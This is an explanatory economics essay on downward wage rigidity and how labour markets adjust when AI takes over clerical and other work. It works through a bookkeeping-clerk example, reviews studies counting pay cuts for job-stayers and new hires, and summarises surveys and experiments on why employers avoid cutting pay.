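# Downward wage rigidity and how labour markets adjust when AI replaces work

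## What happens when AI replaces work and wages cannot fall?

Downward nominal wage rigidity is the tendency of money wages not to fall when demand for labour falls. Employers raise pay in good years but rarely cut the pay of existing employees in bad ones, and economists have long used this reluctance to explain why recessions bring unemployment. The spread of artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same problem, because AI systems now do part of the daily work of clerks, support agents and programmers, such as writing text, answering customers and producing computer code. If employers need fewer hours of that work, lower pay could in principle keep most current workers in their jobs, but when pay doesn't fall, employers adjust in other ways, such as leaving vacancies unfilled, laying off workers or offering new hires worse terms.

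Economists judge whether pay for a kind of work is too high or too low by comparing it with the market-clearing wage, the wage at which everyone willing to do the work for that pay can find it. Downward rigidity matters only where this wage falls. If AI makes a worker more valuable, the employer has to offer more, and a reluctance to cut pay doesn't prevent that. AI can raise the market-clearing wage for some kinds of work and lower it for others.

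### How AI lowers and raises the demand for work

Economists who study automation often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, employers need fewer hours of labour for the same output (the displacement effect). The machine also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it and employers need more labour for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). The technology may also create new tasks, such as checking what an AI system has written. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call this the reinstatement effect and hold that it always raises the demand for labour. It may not keep pace with displacement, however. They attribute the slower growth of employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

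Suppose AI takes over 30% of the hours that a bookkeeping clerk spends on each set of accounts. If the number of accounts stays the same, employers need 30% less clerical labour. But accounts are now cheaper to prepare, so small firms that used to do without a bookkeeper may start buying the service. If the number of accounts rises by 29%, demand for clerks falls by about 10% (0.70 × 1.29 ≈ 0.90). If the number rises by more than 43%, demand for clerks increases, and so does the market-clearing wage.

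Some theory points to higher wages for the economy as a whole. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, models an economy that produces with labour, physical capital and AI capital, and derives the percentage change in the wage for each 1% of extra AI capital:

wage effect = (1 − α)s − ρs

The term (1 − α)s is the productivity effect and ρs is the displacement effect, where α is the share of physical capital in production, s is AI's share of the combined contribution of labour and AI, and ρ rises with the ease of replacing labour by AI. Yango sets α at 0.33, s at 0.206 and ρ at 0.5. Ten per cent more AI capital then raises the wage by 1.38% through productivity and lowers it by 1.03% through displacement, a net gain of about 0.35%. More AI capital lowers the wage if ρ exceeds 1 − α, which is equivalent to an elasticity of substitution between labour and AI above about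 3. Yango places that threshold above existing estimates. But estimates from earlier machines are a weak guide, because an AI system that can do more of a job unaided is by definition a closer substitute for the person who does it.

Autor and Kausik (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Resolving the automation paradox* by looking at the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour, so automation that shrinks the share still raises the wage if output per hour grows enough to more than offset the fall. They estimate that this condition holds in all twelve industrial countries they examine. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the labour share goes with a 2.4% rise in the average wage. These estimates assume competitive markets. If the labour share falls because employers have gained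 market power, they expect wages to fall too.

Both results concern averages, and Autor and Kausik add that wages in some sectors may drop even while the average rises. Higher pay for electricians may not help a bookkeeping clerk, for example. Rigidity matters for the kinds of work where displacement outweighs the effects that raise wages, and the rest of the argument assumes such a case.

### A worked example

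Suppose 1,000 bookkeeping clerks each earn $50,000 a year. At that wage, employers want 1,000 clerks, and 1,000 people want the work. AI then cuts the number of clerks employers want at that wage by 10%, to 900.

How far pay must fall depends on two elasticities. The demand elasticity, assumed here to be 1, is the percentage by which employers increase the number of clerks they want when pay falls by 1%. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which the number of willing clerks shrinks when pay falls by 1%. It is assumed to be 0.25, because most clerks have no other work that pays nearly as well. Each 1% cut in pay therefore closes 1.25 points of the 10-point gap between the clerks available and the clerks wanted, so pay has to fall by 8% (10 ÷ 1.25) to close it. At the new wage, 2% of the clerks no longer want the work, and employers have jobs for the rest.

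| | Before AI | Pay free to fall | Pay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual pay | $50,000 | $46,000 | $50,000 |
| Clerks employed | 1,000 | 980 | 900 |
| People who want the work at that pay | 1,000 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Total pay of all clerks | $50.0m | $45.1m | $45.0m |

With a fixed wage, employment falls by the full 10%, and all 100 people without a job would still take one at $50,000. About 80 of them would also have taken one at $46,000, and employers would have hired them at that wage. Rigidity therefore causes about 80 of the job losses in this example, and the other 20 would have happened even if the wage could fall.

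With a demand elasticity of 1, the clerks as a group lose roughly a tenth of their total pay whether or not wages can fall. This would not hold exactly for other elasticities. If wages can fall, nearly every clerk loses $4,000, but if they can't, 100 clerks lose their whole salary, less whatever they can earn or claim elsewhere, and the other 900 lose nothing.

The assumed supply elasticity calls for some caution because the results depend heavily on it. Suppose clerks could move easily into other office jobs, giving a supply elasticity of 2. With perfectly flexible wages, pay would then fall by only 3.3% and employment by 6.7%. With a supply elasticity of zero, pay would fall by 10% and no jobs would be lost. In the first case, an observer who saw many lost jobs and almost steady pay might wrongly blame rigid wages, because figures on jobs and pay alone do not show whether wages are rigid.

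### Which wage cannot fall, and whose

The example leaves out inflation, which reduces the value of a frozen wage. If the clerks' pay stays at $50,000 while prices rise by 3% a year, after three years it buys what about $45,800 bought at the start. The real wage, meaning what the pay can buy, has then fallen by slightly more than the 8% in the example, although nobody has had a pay cut. Inflation can therefore lower real wages despite nominal rigidity, and higher inflation lowers them faster. It cannot do this under real rigidity, where a contract ties pay to the price index or workers successfully insist on rises that match the cost of living.

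The pay of a whole occupation can also fall relative to other pay. Wage compression here means a fall in pay for AI-exposed work relative to what it would have been without AI. If clerks would have had rises of 4% a year but instead get none for two years, their pay ends 7.5% below where it would have been, even though payroll records show no cut. The phrase also commonly means a narrowing of pay gaps between groups of workers. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) quotes economists who use it that way when they link AI exposure to a shrinking pay advantage for college graduates.

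The effect on hiring also depends on whose pay is rigid. An employer may refuse to cut the salaries of current staff yet advertise the next vacancy at a lower salary. The new hire's wage is what matters in deciding whether to fill that vacancy, because the employer pays current staff the same either way. Pay can therefore be rigid for job-stayers, the workers who remain with the same employer, but flexible for new hires. If starting pay falls freely, employers may go on hiring, and the average wage falls gradually as new hires replace people who leave. If starting pay is rigid too, or if employers will not pay new hires less than existing staff in similar jobs, hiring shrinks.

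### Margins of adjustment

Economists call each way in which a labour market can respond to lower demand a margin of adjustment. An employer facing the clerks' situation has several, and can use more than one at a time:

- Base pay, the contracted salary. The employer can cut it, freeze it while prices rise, or offer less to newcomers.
- Bonuses and hours. A smaller bonus or less overtime lowers the wage bill and leaves the contracted salary alone.
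- Hiring. The employer leaves vacancies open and lets the workforce shrink as people retire or resign, a process known as attrition.
- Layoffs.
- Movement to other work, either to different tasks under the same employer or to a different occupation altogether.

Who bears the loss depends on which of these margins employers use. If a tenth of clerks leave voluntarily each year, employers can go from 1,000 clerks to 900 in a year without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who leave. The loss then falls on the hundred people who would otherwise have been hired, and counts of layoffs don't include them.

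Movement is the least visible margin of adjustment, because employment figures do not record changes of duties within a job. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) finds in US survey data that, since the arrival of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, job-finding and job-switching rates have fallen more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for other groups. These workers have also changed activities within their jobs noticeably more, relative to others. Some of the adjustment thus seems to take place within jobs that workers keep.

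### Slower adjustment or a different loss

One possibility is that rigidity only slows the adjustment for the clerks. For a few years, pay is too high and employment is lower than it need be. Then inflation and lower-paid new hires bring the real wage down to the level it would have reached at once if pay could fall. As that happens, employers again want 980 clerks, and most of the missing jobs return. In this case, a forecast of falling pay is correct, but the fall comes later than predicted.

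Wage rigidity may instead shift the adjustment from pay to jobs. While pay is stuck at $50,000, employers reorganise the office around AI, and the clerks who lost their jobs retrain, retire or stop looking for work. By the time the real wage has fallen, the 80 jobs that a prompt fall in pay would have saved no longer exist. Pay may then never fall as far as it would have if wages were flexible, because fewer people are competing for the work. Outsiders, meaning people without a secure job, bear most of the loss.

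A temporary excess of job losses might have permanent effects, because some displaced workers leave the labour force rather than wait to retrain. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares two paths to the same final amount of automation. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level on the slower path and 4.4 years on the faster one. Retraining capacity is limited, so the queue is longer when more workers are displaced at once, and more of them decide that waiting is not worth it. The share who persistently leave the labour force rises from 8% on the slower path to 26% on the faster one. These figures do not measure the effect of rigid wages, because the paper models retraining and lets pay move freely in the sector that takes people in. But they suggest that rigid wages might have lasting effects if they concentrate job losses. In the clerks' case, fixed pay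 sends 100 people into the queue at once, where flexible pay would have sent 20.

Research on the AI period so far does not clearly support either reading. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, find in US payroll records that young workers in exposed occupations have lost ground in employment while base pay has barely diverged. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, find nearly the reverse, with lower wages in exposed US occupations and no detectable change in overall employment. Both teams study the years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and rank occupations mainly by the same AI exposure score, which measures how far AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. Lost jobs with steady pay resemble the fixed-wage column of the table, but they could also result from workers moving easily to other occupations.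 Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer sticky wages as only one possible explanation. The other is that AI raises pay in some jobs by removing simple tasks while lowering it in others by removing expert tasks.

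## How rigid is pay, for current staff and for new hires?

Sticky wages can explain why jobs are lost while pay holds steady only if employers avoid cutting pay. Economists have counted pay cuts in payrolls, pay slips and household surveys for decades but still disagree about how common they are. Some studies find that 2% of workers who stay in their jobs take a pay cut in a given year, while others find 20% or more. Much of the gap comes from what each study counts as pay.

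### Current staff

The lowest counts of pay cuts come from the records of ADP, the largest payroll-processing company in the United States, which show base pay as the employer entered it. *Aggregate Nominal Wage Adjustments* (Grigsby, Hurst and Yildirmaz, 2019) uses ADP data for 2008 to 2016, when the company handled the pay of about one US worker in eight. Its sample is a million people chosen at random from firms with more than 50 employees. Over twelve months, 63.9% of job-stayers got a rise in base pay, about a third saw no change and 2.4% took a cut. Salaried staff took cuts somewhat more often (3.6%) than hourly staff (1.8%). The version published in 2021 gives similar figures, with 2% taking a cut and about 35% seeing no change.

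The median cut was 6.6%, close to the 8% by which the clerks' pay had to fall in the earlier example. So employers do sometimes make cuts of that size, but only about one in forty workers who stayed in the same job took any pay cut in a year.

Pay was somewhat more flexible during the Great Recession of 2008 and 2009. In 2009 and 2010, 4.2% of workers who stayed in their jobs took a cut in base pay over twelve months, compared with 2.0% from 2012 to 2016. Freezes were far more common than cuts in both periods, affecting 43% of these workers in the first and 31% in the second. Most employers under pressure seem to have frozen pay rather than cut it.

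Fallick, Lettau and Wascher (2016), in *Downward Nominal Wage Rigidity in the United States*, reach a similar view using a federal survey in which employers report the average pay of particular jobs. The survey covered nearly 20,000 jobs a year from 1982 to 2014. The share of jobs with exactly the same pay as a year earlier rose from 11% in 2008 to about 20% in 2010. Using several statistical methods, they found no evidence that the distress of the recession had made pay more flexible, although at least one of the three had expected it to. Pay was less rigid after the recession than in the 1990s by one method, but the decline in rigidity began before the recession. A later revision by Fallick, Villar and Wascher, under the same title, again found no sign that the recession had reduced rigidity.

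Pay freezes look rare in the survey compared with the one-third in the ADP records because the survey averages pay over everyone in a job. That average changes whenever a well-paid veteran leaves and a lower-paid recruit arrives, even if nobody's pay changes. In jobs where the number of employees stayed the same from one year to the next, pay was unchanged in 30% of cases, close to the ADP figure.

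British data show that pay freezes are considerably more common at small employers than at large ones. *The Extent of Downward Nominal Wage Rigidity* (Schaefer and Singleton, 2021) uses a survey of 1% of British employees from 2006 to 2018, which employers must by law answer from their payrolls. The survey separates basic pay from overtime and other extras, and records whether each person has been in the same job for more than a year. In firms with up to 50 employees, the chance of a year-long freeze in basic hourly pay was 27% for salaried staff and 34% for hourly staff, after allowing for other characteristics. In firms with more than 5,000 employees, it was 15%. The ADP sample leaves out small firms, so it may slightly understate how often US pay is frozen.

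Schaefer and Singleton also found that when inflation is low, employers give smaller rises than they otherwise would. This fits a theory in which employers are careful about granting rises they know will be hard to reverse. Rigidity can therefore slow pay growth in good years as well as prevent cuts in bad ones.

A severe enough shock can overcome employers' reluctance to cut pay. Grigsby, Hurst and colleagues (2021), in *Nominal Wage Adjustments during the Pandemic Recession*, found as many pay cuts in three months of 2020 as in the whole Great Recession. These cuts fell mainly on high earners and were fairly short-lived. They were concentrated in the firms that shed the most jobs, so employers do not seem to have cut pay instead of jobs.

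### Why other studies find more cuts

Elsby and Solon (2019), in *How Prevalent Is Downward Rigidity in Nominal Wages?*, think economists should reconsider the assumption that employers cannot cut pay. They compiled payroll and pay-slip data from twelve sources in eleven countries, including Britain, West Germany, Italy, Mexico and South Korea. In periods of low inflation, 15–25% of job-stayers typically earned less than a year earlier, and fewer than 8% earned exactly the same. The exceptions were places where the law forbids pay cuts and times when inflation was so high that employers didn't need them.

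In a British household survey from the early 1990s that recorded whether respondents checked their pay slips, 18% of those who checked had taken a pay cut and 5.6% had no change, at a time when inflation averaged about 3%. Payroll data from Washington State, which unusually for the US requires employers to report hours as well as earnings, give a similar result. *How Prevalent Is Downward Rigidity in Nominal Wages?* (Jardim, Solon and Vigdor, 2019) compared pay four quarters apart in 40 periods between 2005 and 2015, and in every period at least 20% of job-stayers had taken a nominal pay cut. Grigsby and colleagues report that Kurmann and McEntarfer also found a share of about 20%, using federal data that link Washington workers to their employers.

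These findings weaken an older explanation for frequent pay cuts, which was that people misreport their wages. Employers supply the Washington figures, so workers' faulty memories can't explain the many cuts there. Misreporting does happen in household surveys, where it can both create false cuts and hide real changes. Someone who earns $20.40 an hour in both years but answers "$20.50" and then "$20" will appear to have taken a cut. Someone whose pay rises from $19.80 to $20.20 may answer "$20" both times and appear to have had their pay frozen.

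The definition of pay matters more. The Washington researchers divide everything a worker earns, including bonuses, commissions and overtime, by the hours worked. In Grigsby and colleagues' data, among people who stayed in their jobs for two calendar years and did not depend on commission, base pay fell for only 2.9%, but base pay and bonuses combined fell for 15.7%. Most of the additional falls were therefore due to a bonus that shrank or was not paid.

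Errors in recorded hours can also look like changes in the hourly wage. Suppose a clerk earns $1,000 for a 40-hour week in two consecutive years, but the employer mistakenly records 41 hours in the second. The calculated hourly wage falls from $25.00 to $24.39, a false cut of 2.4%. Schaefer and Singleton reproduced earlier British findings of frequent cuts, but they also found that the survey's design had probably caused errors in recorded hours, so the earlier studies may have counted too many changes in pay.

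The table sets the main counts side by side. The Washington figures are those that Grigsby and colleagues give in their own comparison.

| Study | Data and measure of pay | Pay fell over a year | Pay unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grigsby and colleagues | US payrolls, base pay | 2.4% | about 34% |
| Grigsby and colleagues | US payrolls, base pay and bonuses | 15.7% | about 9% |
| Jardim and colleagues | Washington State, all pay per hour | about 21% | 6% |
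| Kurmann and McEntarfer | Washington State, all pay per hour | 20% | about 8% |
| Smith, cited by Elsby and Solon | British pay slips | 18% | 5.6% |

Base pay is probably the better measure of how wages respond to a lasting fall in demand, although Elsby and Solon are right that employers often pay a worker less than the year before. Grigsby and colleagues found that a worker's base wage strongly predicts the next year's (a coefficient of 0.775), while a bonus predicts almost nothing about the next one (0.016). Withholding a bonus saves an employer money once, whereas cutting base pay saves money for as long as the worker stays. Bonuses also matter mostly to the well paid. In the top quarter of earners, 23.6% had a fall in base pay and bonuses combined, but hardly anyone in the bottom quarter did. So a well-paid programmer's total pay may be fairly flexible, while a bookkeeping clerk's is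 close to rigid.

### Why starting pay matters for hiring

All of these counts concern people who already have jobs. The economist Christopher Pissarides argued in 2009 that they are the wrong people to look at if one wants to explain why hiring falls. A job usually lasts for years, so an employer who is thinking of filling a vacancy compares everything the new person will produce with everything that person will cost:

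value of filling the job = present value of output − present value of wages − cost of hiring

Present value here means the sum of future amounts, with later years counting for less. The pay of current staff doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose an employer expects a new clerk to stay for five years and bring in $48,000 a year. Ignoring hiring costs and discounting, the employer would lose $10,000 over the five years if the job paid $50,000 a year, and so won't hire. If it paid $46,000, the employer would gain $10,000 and will hire. Existing clerks may earn $50,000 in either case.

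A new hire soon becomes a job-stayer, which complicates the argument. If the employer can't cut pay later, the starting wage is the least the job will cost for years, so an employer who fears that demand will keep falling has more reason to offer a low starting wage or not hire at all. Elsby and Solon make the related point that rigid pay for current staff can discourage hiring by making the whole path of future wages more rigid. In some economists' models, the pay of existing staff matters more than starting pay. But in the standard model of hiring and job search, the question is whether pay for new hires can fall.

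### Bankers, baristas and the composition effect

For a long time, the evidence suggested that new hires' pay could fall. In surveys, their average pay rose more in booms and fell more in recessions than the pay of workers who stayed in their jobs. *Downward Rigidity in the Wage for New Hires* (Hazell and Taska, 2023; published in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025) explains why such averages can mislead. It imagines an economy with only well-paid bankers and low-paid baristas.

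Suppose bankers start at $60 an hour and baristas at $15. In a good year, employers hire 50 of each, so the average new hire earns $37.50. In a bad year, they hire 40 bankers and 60 baristas at the same wages, and the average falls 12% to $33. If employers instead cut both wages by 5% but hire 60 bankers and 40 baristas, the average rises to $39.90.

Economists call this a composition effect, a change in average pay that comes from a change in who is employed and not from a change in anyone's pay. Hazell and Taska split the change in the average into two parts:

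change in average pay ≈ changes in pay within each job + changes in the mix of jobs

The same effect can distort figures on how AI affects pay. If employers stop recruiting junior programmers, programmers' average pay goes up even if nobody gets a rise.

Who moves between jobs also changes over the business cycle. Equitable Growth's *The continued rigidity of wages in the United States* describes work by Gertler, Huckfeldt and Trigari, who distinguish people hired from unemployment from those who switch jobs. In good times more people move to better-paid jobs that suit them better, which makes average starting pay look flexible. Gertler and colleagues found that pay for people hired from unemployment moved only weakly with the cycle.

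Grigsby and colleagues dealt with the problem by matching each person who changed employers with people already working at the new firm who were of similar age and had earned a similar wage the year before, then comparing their pay growth. In the recession, the newcomers' pay growth fell by only about 0.2 percentage points relative to that of existing staff. Unemployment was roughly three percentage points higher at the time, so new hires' pay was only very slightly more flexible.

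### What employers offer for the same job

Hazell and Taska removed the composition effect more directly, by following the job instead of the worker. They used online job advertisements from January 2010 to June 2020, collected by the company Burning Glass Technologies. They defined a job as one job title at one workplace with one pay period, such as barista at a particular branch of Starbucks, and compared the wages in successive advertisements for it. For example, a hospital company in St. Cloud, Minnesota, advertised for a health unit coordinator in 21 different quarters over seven years, and whenever the hourly wage changed, it went up.

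Advertised wages usually stayed the same from one quarter to the next, changing about once every five to six quarters. In any quarter, the chance of a rise was about 12% and the chance of a fall about 4%, so rises were three to four times as common as falls. There were also many small rises but few small falls, which suggests that something kept wages from slipping just below their old level.

They then compared changes in advertised pay with changes in the state's unemployment rate, allowing the effect to differ between rising and falling unemployment. When unemployment fell by one percentage point, the wage for the same job rose by about 1.35%. When unemployment rose by one point, the wage hardly moved (+0.05%). Their preferred version, which also removes nationwide movements, shows a 0.05% wage fall when unemployment rises by one point and an even stronger response when it falls. Estimating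 a single response for both directions gives −0.65%, which suggests that starting pay is moderately flexible, but all of that flexibility comes from periods when unemployment was falling. Real wages behaved much the same way, falling by only 0.10–0.15% for each point of extra unemployment.

The same exercise no longer detected the rigidity when it used average pay instead of pay for the same job. The margin of error became about twenty times as large, because the share of low-wage jobs among new advertisements varied widely from quarter to quarter.

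Employers seem to lower pay offers to new hires more readily than the salaries of existing staff. Advertised pay fell in about 4% of quarters, whereas the ADP records show cuts in base pay for 0.9% of job-stayers in a quarter. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since some advertisements quote total pay instead of base pay. Hazell and Taska may therefore go slightly too far in concluding that pay is roughly as rigid for newcomers as for existing staff. They suggest that employers may want to treat the two groups alike. But employers did not lower offers more often when unemployment rose, and the response of offers to unemployment is what matters for a theory of hiring in recessions.

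Pay may behave differently in other countries. Martins, Solon and Thomas tracked pay in jobs that Portuguese firms filled regularly between 1982 and 2008, and found that real starting wages moved strongly with the business cycle. Like Hazell and Taska, they found that pay was about as flexible for new hires as for existing staff, but pay for both groups was more flexible in Portugal.

### How far the advertisements can be trusted

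The sample has about three million vacancies but represents only 0.8% of all US vacancies. It includes only advertisements that gave a single wage rather than a range, named the job and the workplace, and appeared in more than one quarter. About 63% of the advertisements quote hourly pay and only 28% an annual salary, so there is less evidence on salaried jobs such as programming. However, Hazell and Taska found the same asymmetry in each of five broad groups of occupations, and when they included advertisements with pay ranges.

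New hires may not earn exactly the advertised wage, because some bargain over pay. In one survey, however, at least 30% and perhaps as many as 65% of workers took a new job without bargaining. Advertised pay was just as rigid in occupations where bargaining is rare, and there the advertised and actual wage should be nearly the same. Where bargaining is common, an employer could lower starting pay by refusing to go above the advertised wage, and the data would not show the change.

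The more serious weakness is that the main downturn in the sample is the pandemic recession. Demand for labour collapsed in the spring of 2020, but some people also stayed away from work for fear of illness, and a shortage of willing workers can hold wages up without any rigidity. Hazell and Taska tried to address this in several ways. Advertised pay did not fall as unemployment rose when they left out 2020, when they looked only at occupations that people can do from home, or when they used swings in the oil price that hit states such as Texas. Another method, based on each state's mix of industries, suggested that pay fell by 0.45% for each extra percentage point of unemployment. That estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be zero. Even if it is right, starting pay would fall by less than 3% if unemployment rose by six points.

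### A recession is not a lasting fall in demand

None of this evidence concerns an occupation for which demand has fallen permanently. In a recession, an employer can expect demand to return within a year or two and may prefer to freeze pay and wait. If AI has taken over part of the clerks' work, waiting doesn't help, and the case for a lower wage gets stronger each year.

Pay seems less rigid over two years than over one. Fallick and colleagues found that 16% of jobs had the same pay as one year earlier, but only 7% had the same pay as two years earlier. By their simplest measure, which is an upper bound, rigidity blocked 48% of would-be cuts over one year and 32% over two. An employer who can't cut pay this year can give a smaller rise next year. This suggests that a slow decline in demand would cause less trouble than a sudden one, although some rigidity remained over two years.

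A recession also affects most employers at once, which may make cuts easier to impose. Grigsby and colleagues found that even growing firms cut pay more often during the Great Recession than growing firms did afterwards, and they suggest that a cut is easier when many other firms are making one. An employer might find it harder to defend a pay cut for clerks who lose out to AI while their colleagues get normal rises. Pressure concentrated on one industry did have some effect, although most workers there still took no cut. About 10% of job-stayers in construction, one of the industries the recession hit hardest, took a cut in 2009, compared with 3% in finance, insurance and real estate.

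Hazell and Taska came closest to testing a single line of work in a check that replaced unemployment with employment growth in each industry. Advertised pay again rose when the industry expanded and did not fall when it contracted. But the check covers quarterly changes in industries, not occupations, and all of its data predate ChatGPT, so it cannot show what has happened to starting pay in AI-exposed jobs.

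AI may also change the job itself. An employer could replace an advertisement for a bookkeeper at $50,000 with one for an "accounts assistant" at $44,000 who checks the software's work. A method that tracks pay by job title would count these as two different jobs and record no fall in pay. Hazell and Taska found that the average pay across all of a workplace's advertisements was similarly rigid, so employers don't seem to have used new titles much to get round rigid wages before 2020. But they had less reason to when the work was changing more slowly.

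People can also lose pay by moving to a new job, even when no employer lowers the wage for any job. In the ADP records, 38% of those who changed employers had a lower base wage a year later, by 18.5% on average. Clerks who lose their jobs to AI and take other work could lose pay this way while the remaining clerks' pay stays the same.

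## Why do employers avoid cutting pay?

Employers who keep pay steady in a downturn mostly say they fear that cutting it would harm morale. *A Depressed Labor Market as Explained by Participants* (Bewley, 1995) reported on 334 interviews about the US recession of the early 1990s, most of them with managers and business owners in Connecticut. These employers wanted staff who would cooperate, use their initiative and sometimes put the firm's interests before their own, and they thought a pay cut would destroy that goodwill. They worried more about the organisation eventually falling apart than about an immediate drop in output, which most did not expect.

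According to *Work Motivation* (Bewley, 1999), a pay cut hurts workers in two ways. They have to live on less, which distracts them and makes them blame the company. They also feel insulted. Many are used to regular rises and see them as recognition of good work, so they see a cut as a sign that the company is unhappy with them, even if everybody's pay falls.

A layoff also damages morale, but the people it hurts most leave the firm. Those who remain soon recover if they don't expect more layoffs, whereas staff whose pay is cut stay and resent it. Most of the employers Bewley interviewed also doubted that lower pay would save many jobs. Production labour was a small part of their costs, and they had enough market power that slightly lower prices would not have raised sales much. The worked example assumed that a 1% fall in pay leads employers to want 1% more clerks, but these employers thought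 the response in their own firms was much weaker.

Employers could have replaced their staff with unemployed people willing to work for less. But they thought that replacing some of them would upset the rest, and that replacing all of them would cost too much in recruitment and training. Unemployed people also found it hard to undercut those with jobs. Most employers offering good permanent jobs avoided applicants who had earned 20–30% more elsewhere, because they expected them to be discontented and to leave as soon as something better came up. An employer offering $40,000 might have the same doubts about a bookkeeper who lost a $50,000 job to AI.

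### What other surveys found

Bewley found many interviewees through personal contacts and let them talk freely, so the interviews can't show how common each view is. They also record managers' beliefs about workers, which may be wrong. Howitt (2002) reviewed Bewley's book on the interviews in *Looking Inside the Labor Market* and took the answers seriously, mainly because they agreed so closely with each other and with other surveys. Every employer expected trouble from cutting the pay of existing staff. Sixty-nine percent said it would hurt morale, and most of the others expected people to quit.

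Campbell and Kamlani (1997), in *The Reasons for Wage Rigidity*, surveyed 184 firms and found the strongest support for two explanations. After a pay cut, workers would make less effort, and the most productive would leave, since they usually have the best chance of finding another job. Layoffs, unlike pay cuts, let the employer choose who leaves.

Howitt reports that these managers expected a 10% pay cut to reduce effort by about 20% on average. If they were right, a cut would lose money. A clerk whose pay fell from $50,000 to $45,000 would do only 80% as much work, so getting the original amount done would cost $56,250.

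For an earlier survey, *A Shred of Evidence on Theories of Wage Stickiness* (1989), Blinder and Choi interviewed managers at 19 firms. The managers thought fairness mattered a great deal, but the interviews also provided evidence against the theory that lower pay leaves a firm with worse workers. Campbell and Kamlani's result probably deserves more weight because they surveyed far more firms and asked specifically about who quits.

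A much larger European survey also supports this. *Why Firms Avoid Cutting Wages*, by Du Caju, Kosma and colleagues, analyses answers that national central banks collected from 14,975 firms in 14 countries between mid-2007 and early 2008. Managers rated eight possible reasons for not cutting base pay. The table shows the percentage of firms, weighted by employment, that called each reason relevant or very relevant.

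| Reason for not cutting base pay | All firms | Euro area | Outside the euro area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower morale or effort | 86% | 87% | 82% |
| The best staff would leave | 86% | 84% | 90% |
| Regulation or collective agreements | 74% | 85% | 43% |
| Harder to attract new workers | 72% | 70% | 76% |
| More spending on hiring and training | 70% | 69% | 72% |
| Workers compare pay with other firms | 67% | 68% | 65% |
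| Damage to the firm's reputation | 60% | 58% | 64% |
| An unwritten understanding that pay stays stable | 59% | 55% | 70% |

Only 2.4% of the firms had cut pay in the previous five years. Those that had gave less weight to most of the obstacles, including morale. They may have cut pay because they had less to fear, or they may have learned from experience that a cut does less harm than managers expect.

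### How workers respond to a cut

*Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?* (Kube, Maréchal and Puppe, 2010) tested workers' behaviour directly in an experiment at a German university library. For the experiment, 68 people took a one-day job entering books into a database, advertised at a projected €15 an hour. Just before they started, some learned that they would get €10 instead, and others €20. The rest got €15. The workers were given no reason for the changes and did not know they were in an experiment.

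Workers paid €10 entered 21% fewer books than those paid €15, and the gap lasted throughout the six-hour day. Workers paid €20 entered no more than those paid €15. Resentment is the likelier explanation for the lower output at €10, because the workers had no chance of another job there and so could not gain better pay later by slowing down.

The library still saved money. Pay fell by a third and output by about a fifth, so each entry cost roughly 15% less, and the workers on €10 made fewer mistakes. The experiment supports employers' belief that workers retaliate, but not their belief that a cut costs more than it saves. In a lasting job, an employer would also face resignations and damage to work that is harder to measure. But a firm whose tasks are simple and easy to count might gain from a cut, even if its staff resent it.

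British employers seem to cut pay more often where staff have less freedom to retaliate. *Why Wages Don't Fall in Jobs with Incomplete Contracts* (Fongoni, Schaefer and Singleton, 2024) linked payroll records to a survey that asked managers how much discretion employees had over how they did their work. Managers said that university lecturers had a great deal and air traffic controllers had none. Allowing for other characteristics of the worker and the job, the chance of a cut in basic pay over a year was 11.6% if the manager thought employees had some discretion and 20.6% otherwise. The comparison can't prove that discretion stops employers from cutting pay, but it links managers' beliefs to actual pay.

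AI could change how much discretion a job involves. A clerk who used to type in invoices and now judges the doubtful cases has more discretion, so an employer would have more to lose from the clerk's resentment. Software that records every step of the work would have the opposite effect. Both points are inferences, because Fongoni and colleagues did not study AI.

Studies of long-term jobs also link pay cuts to resignations, lower output, absence or counterproductive behaviour. Fongoni and colleagues cite several, including work on sales staff by Coviello, Deserranno and Persico. Workers may even retaliate when their pay rises less than they had hoped. The economist Alexandre Mas studied police in New Jersey, where an arbitrator could settle a pay dispute by choosing one side's final offer. In the months after the police lost, arrest rates were lower and reported crime was higher than after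 they won. Kube and colleagues caution that workers in such studies stay with their employer, so they may be slowing down to get a better deal next time.

People seem to mind less when inflation reduces the value of their pay than when their employer cuts it. In a laboratory experiment described in Economist Writing Every Day's *Free download* (2022), some subjects playing employers cut the wages of their "employees". The employees retaliated by working less, and the employers would probably have done better to leave wages alone. The reaction was much weaker when inflation lowered the value of an unchanged wage. Bewley found that staff tolerate rises slightly below inflation, although employers thought that a rapid fall in real pay would also hurt morale.

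### Cuts that did little damage

Bewley wrote that the effects of actual pay cuts were "not very bad in most cases", and suggested that employers may have made cuts only where they expected them to succeed. But in Bewley's later book, according to Howitt, 51% of the 55 employers with experience of pay cuts said the cuts caused serious morale problems, and 19% said morale did not suffer.

The best-known case is US airline pilots, who took large and permanent pay cuts after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In Microeconomic Insights, Steven Davis and Pawel Krolikowski cite it as an example of cuts that caused no lasting, material fall in productivity. But the study of pilots that Kube and colleagues discuss measures effort by flight delays, which depend on much else besides the pilots.

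The airlines were also in obvious financial trouble, which makes staff more likely to accept a cut. The employers Bewley interviewed thought they could usually persuade workers to accept lower pay if it would prevent many layoffs or keep the business open. Howitt reports that more than 80% of the 170 Swedish manufacturers Agell and Lundborg surveyed said workers would accept a cut only if at least half of the firm's jobs were at risk.

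Explaining the reason for a pay cut also helps. Fongoni and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which workers reduced their effort less after a cut if they knew that the employer's profits had fallen for outside reasons. In their own British data, cuts in jobs that gave workers discretion were more common where managers told staff about upcoming organisational changes.

### Contracts, insurance and pay equity

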